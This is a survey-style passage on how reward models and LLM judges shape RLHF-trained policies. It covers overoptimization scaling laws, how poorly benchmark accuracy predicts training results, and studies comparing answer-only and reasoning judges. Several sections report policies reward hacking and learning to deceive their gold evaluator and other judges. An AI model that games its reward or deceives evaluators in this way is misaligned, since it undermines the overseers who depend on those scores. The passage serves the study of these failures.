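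One reason may be that win rates limit the influence of an extreme score. In a group of eight, a single response that scores far above the rest can have an advantage of up to +2.65. With win rates and no ties, the best response always gets +1.53. If a policy finds a trick that the judge greatly overrates, win rates still reward it, but less than raw scores would.

*RRC*'s tables don't include a scalar model whose scores were converted to ranks. Such a baseline would need only eight passes per group and no comparisons. Without it, the experiments can't show how much of RRC's lead over the scalar judge comes from the generative judge's verdicts and how much from using ranks instead of raw scores.

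## Which kind of judge trains the better model?

Neither answer-only judges nor reasoning judges consistently train the better model. Two studies from 2026 compared them directly. In one, policies trained with the best reasoning judges got higher ratings, but in the other, policies trained with answer-only judges usually did. In both, a judge that was more accurate on test data sometimes trained a worse policy. Accuracy gives some indication of how useful a judge will be in training, but small differences in accuracy don't reliably show which judge will be more useful.

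### Why a test score can mislead

A benchmark tests a judge on a fixed set of responses. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmark accuracy can therefore be misleading if the benchmark's prompts or responses are very different from those in training. The policy's responses also keep changing, because training moves the policy towards whatever the judge rewards.

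Suppose judge X picks the better response in 85% of pairs and makes random errors. Judge Y errs only when exactly one response in a pair ends with a summary. It always picks that response, which is the worse one half the time. If 5% of the test responses end with a summary, Y is right on about 95% of pairs and looks much better than X.

During training, X's errors push the policy in different directions and largely cancel out. Y's errors all push it toward writing more summaries. When half of its responses have one, Y's accuracy on them has fallen to 75%. Once every response has a summary, Y is right every time because summaries no longer distinguish one response from another, but training on Y has still left the policy writing useless summaries.

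The damage from an error also depends on the pair, as Raychev and colleagues show for DPO. Let $\Delta$ be the policy's log-probability margin for the better response over the worse one, relative to the reference policy. If the judge reverses the label, the gradient of the loss changes by

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla \ell_{\text{right}} = \beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly DPO ties the policy to the reference. The size and direction of $\nabla\Delta$ vary from pair to pair, so two judges with the same error rate can change the policy in different ways.

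### The first gold evaluator

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a policy's quality changes as its reward rises. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the standard of quality. Most later experiments on this question follow the same design.

The gold evaluator was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and scalar models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters were trained on 90,000 of those labels. Each scalar model scored the responses of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy during PPO or best-of-N selection. The gold evaluator scored the same responses, but the policy never received its scores.

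The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the reward from the smaller judge kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the judge and the method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO. In best-of-N selection, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 5.9 for the best of 1,000 responses and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to 60,000.

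Larger judges had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and didn't raise the gold score a policy reached at a given distance.

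Random noise in the judge's scores can't explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the share of any rise in reward that reflects real quality is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, half of the gain in reward is a real gain in quality, so quality rises more slowly than the reward but never falls. When quality does fall, Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the policy's responses becoming unlike those the judge learned from. For example, a judge may have learned that longer answers are better because that was true of its training data. The policy can then write answers so long that extra length stops helping.

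They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge actively, and that their formulas might fail for stronger ones.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of decline in DPO and related methods. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well when win rates judged by GPT-4 were used as the gold score.

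*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) used a gold evaluator with 70 billion parameters and judges with 0.6 to 4 billion. It proposes that performance grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons the judge learned from and $K$ is the divergence allowed. Once $K$ passes the limit set by $\log M$, further training brings no gain. Doubling the useful divergence means squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. The formula fitted the measurements closely, with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%.

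### How well does accuracy predict the result?

Gao and colleagues suspected that two judges with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust in training, and found weak evidence for it. Later experiments suggest this is only partly true.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten scalar reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model took a turn as the gold evaluator with the other nine as judges, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the policy's improvement by the improvement it would have made if trained directly on the gold evaluator.

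Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. A correlation of 1 would mean accuracy put the policies in exactly the right order. Judges with similar accuracy could still train quite different policies. For PPO, comparing accuracy and results on the same subject didn't help much either. Accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of only 0.15 with results on mathematics, while accuracy on safety had a correlation of 0.61 with results on ordinary chat.

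Building the test from the Llama policy's own responses raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N. The quality of the responses in the test mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs consisted of one of the best responses and a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy towards responses that rank high. Using several responses per prompt also made the test more predictive.

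Developers may see lower correlations than these in practice. Reversed labels mostly add noise, so the ten models differed more in how often they were wrong than in what they got wrong. Judges with different data and designs also have different systematic faults, such as judge Y's bias toward summaries.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, correlated negatively with how much a reward model improved the policy. Accuracy on examples from the policy's own training prompts was a much better predictor of that improvement.

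*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores on its benchmark track best-of-N results closely and give a helpful signal for PPO. But among eight strong reward models that suited the policy's set-up, benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, while the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score trained the best policy. Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different lines of models, whatever the benchmark score, so a developer who just takes the top model from a leaderboard can do badly.

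A generative judge's justification may be more informative than its verdict. Lai and colleagues compared two judges that scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, but one of them ruined the policy it was used to train. They also found that verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.37 with the results of policy training, while the share of items on which both the verdict and the reasons were right had a correlation of 0.95.

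### Reasoning judges in general chat

Liu and colleagues used the gold-evaluator design to compare policies trained with answer-only and reasoning versions of their Qwen3 judges. Their gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, is itself a reasoning model.

The policies started from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Each wrote eight responses per prompt, the judge scored each response from 0 to 9, and GRPO updated the policy for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, both the judge and the gold evaluator scored the policy's responses to 1,000 new prompts.

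Every policy trained with an answer-only judge ended up reward hacking, whether the judge had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. Most of these policies reached the maximum reward of 9 while their gold scores collapsed. A larger judge led to a higher peak gold score and delayed the collapse, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented it.

Policies trained with 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also reached nearly the maximum reward, but their scores from the gold evaluator rose too. These judges first learned to imitate the gold evaluator's reasoning and were then trained with GRPO. The table compares them with other judges, in order of agreement with the gold evaluator (Krippendorff's alpha).

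| Judge | Agreement | Policies at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B answer-only, with rubrics from the gold evaluator | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B reasoning, distillation and GRPO | 89.3 | High gold scores |
| 14B answer-only | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 8B reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B reasoning, distillation and GRPO | 85.9 | High gold scores |
| 4B reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |

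A judge's agreement with the gold evaluator doesn't predict how well the policies trained with it will score. The distilled 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator less than the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge did, yet its policies got far higher gold scores. The 8-billion-parameter judge trained by GRPO alone had practically the same agreement as the 4-billion-parameter judge, but its policies got low gold scores.

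Distillation and a reasoning format weren't always enough to make a judge train good policies. The distilled judge with 1.7 billion parameters led to milder reward hacking than its answer-only counterpart, but the policies trained with it still got worse. Judges that had learned shorter reasoning also trained weaker policies on average. Qwen3 reasoning judges that hadn't been trained on the gold evaluator's scores improved the policies very little.

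A smaller experiment with pairwise judges showed the same pattern. The policy trained with the answer-only judge ended up severely reward hacking, while the one trained with the reasoning judge got high gold scores.

However, the high-scoring policies had learned to deceive the gold evaluator and other language-model judges. Their gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the policies had found an effective strategy. Because the gold scores no longer measured quality, the experiment shows which judges train policies that gpt-oss-120b rates highly, but it doesn't show that those policies write better responses.

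Both groups of policies exploited weaknesses in their judges. The gold evaluator shared the weakness found in the distilled reasoning judge but not the one found in the answer-only judge, so the gold score fell for policies trained with the answer-only judge.

### Answer-only judges in story writing

Raychev and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge on short stories. Their gold evaluator was an answer-only judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of stories labeled by Reddit votes. Its verdicts matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. The researchers then trained smaller Qwen3 judges on those verdicts, using supervised training for the answer-only judges and GRPO for the reasoning judges.

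They trained the policy with online DPO. The policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge compares them in both orders, and the pair is discarded if the verdicts cancel out. The remaining pairs update the policy, which then writes new stories. Every ten steps, the researchers saved stories from the policy for the gold evaluator to compare with stories from other policies. They converted these verdicts into Elo ratings, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

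The reasoning judges were more accurate on the test set at every size, but in seven of eight settings the answer-only judge trained the policy with the higher peak rating. The table gives the answer-only judge's lead in Elo points.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the answer-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
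| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. The intervals account for chance in the comparisons but not for differences between training runs, and the table has only one run for each policy. If neither kind of judge had an advantage, answer-only judges would win at least seven of eight settings about 3.5% of the time. That calculation treats the settings as independent, although four used judges of the same size.

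Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, falling an average of 130 points from their peak by the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained with answer-only judges. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and reasoning judge, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern of reward hacking with scalar models. By step 460, the policy's gold rating was below the 542 of a policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge.

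More training can also make a judge less useful as a source of rewards. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its GRPO training and trained a policy with each version. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced a better policy than the 300-step version. The most accurate version therefore isn't always the best choice, though a single comparison isn't enough evidence that developers should routinely stop training early.

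### How far can these results be trusted?

The story experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge differed in training as well as format. It also covers only creative writing, where reasoning may help less than it does in mathematics or code. It measures success with a learned evaluator that agreed with Reddit votes 79% of the time on stories written by people. That figure doesn't apply to stories by a policy trained for hundreds of steps to score well with a similar judge.

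Raychev and colleagues checked the result with a second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It compared the best stories from each kind of training on 40 prompts in each of two settings. The policies trained with answer-only judges won 42 of the 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 41.7% to 63.1%. The researchers call this inconclusive.

The second judge's results do suggest that the gold evaluator's verdicts exaggerate the difference. The Elo leads of 135 and 269 points in the two settings predict about 27 and 33 wins out of 40, but the second judge gave 17 and 25. Some of this shortfall is expected, because the researchers had picked each policy's snapshot for its high gold rating, which favours snapshots that were rated highly by chance. The second judge also worked from different instructions and saw each pair in only one order.

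A model can also get a high gold rating without writing varied stories. When the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only snapshot began with the same line. An evaluator that compares two stories at a time can't detect this repetition, which a person would notice after reading ten of them.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies conflict less than their main results suggest. In the story experiment, the reasoning judges that lost to the answer-only judges were trained with GRPO without distillation. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges also led to reward hacking when trained this way. Their successful judges had learned from the gold evaluator's reasoning. Raychev and colleagues could not train judges like that because their gold evaluator gave only verdicts.

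This explains why the reasoning judges did poorly on stories, but not why the answer-only judges did better. Comparing the two studies' designs suggests that a judge may do better when it has the same format as the gold evaluator, though neither study tested this. Reasoning judges won in Liu and colleagues' study, where the gold evaluator reasons, and answer-only judges usually won in Raychev and colleagues' study, where it answers at once.

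A judge that reaches its verdicts the same way as the gold evaluator may also make the same mistakes. A policy that learns to exploit those mistakes would then get a higher gold score, or at least one that falls less. Each experiment would therefore partly measure how closely a judge resembles the gold evaluator, rather than how well it trains a policy.

Raychev and colleagues raise a related possibility about their result. As the policy's stories become less like the training data, the judges may revert to the preferences they had before they were trained as judges. The answer-only judges and the gold evaluator might share those preferences, since all are Qwen3 models. The researchers suggest comparing the gold evaluator with its untrained version on early and late stories, but haven't done so.

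A shared format can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues' GRPO-only judges reasoned before their verdicts, as the gold evaluator did, but the policies trained with them still collapsed. The second judge in the story experiment was answer-only and from the same family, yet it didn't clearly prefer the policies trained with answer-only judges. Learning from the gold evaluator's reasoning, or from its verdicts in the right form, may matter more than sharing its format. A direct test would train judges of both kinds on labels from each of two gold evaluators, one that reasons and one that only answers, and then have both evaluators rate the same policies. If the ranking of the judges reversed with the evaluator, their resemblance to it would be the likely cause.

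Differences in training length may also contribute. The policies in the story experiment trained for about 460 steps, while those of Liu and colleagues needed 700 to 1,000 before their gold scores rose sharply. Steps aren't equivalent across the two training methods, but the story policies may have stopped training before they learned anything similar.

The two studies agree that larger answer-only judges led to higher peaks, as larger scalar models had for Gao and colleagues. In the story experiment, the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge was the best of the five sizes for a 4-billion-parameter policy, so a judge much larger than its policy can still be worthwhile. The trend was less regular for reasoning judges, with the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly ahead of the 14-billion-parameter one.

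### Scalar models and human raters

Neither study trained a policy with a scalar model. *RRC*, described earlier, compared scalar and generative judges in the same training loop, and the generative judge did better, though it had also learned from written rationales. A pointwise answer-only judge is mathematically close to a scalar model, so scalar models would probably have led to reward hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiment too. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with scalar models supports this.

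Human ratings would avoid the problem of a gold evaluator that shares the judges' weaknesses. The experiment mentioned earlier from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, had people rate language models trained with different reward models.

Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted these ratings better than other measures, such as how well a reward model ranked whole language models or how accurate it was on questions with checkable answers. Among those questions, mathematics was the most informative subject. These results are more favorable to accuracy than those of most gold-evaluator experiments, but they don't compare answer-only judges with reasoning judges.

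For nearly every measure, scores from the lower end of a reward model's range predicted the human ratings better than its average score did. The paper explains that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training, even if the judge is good in the others.
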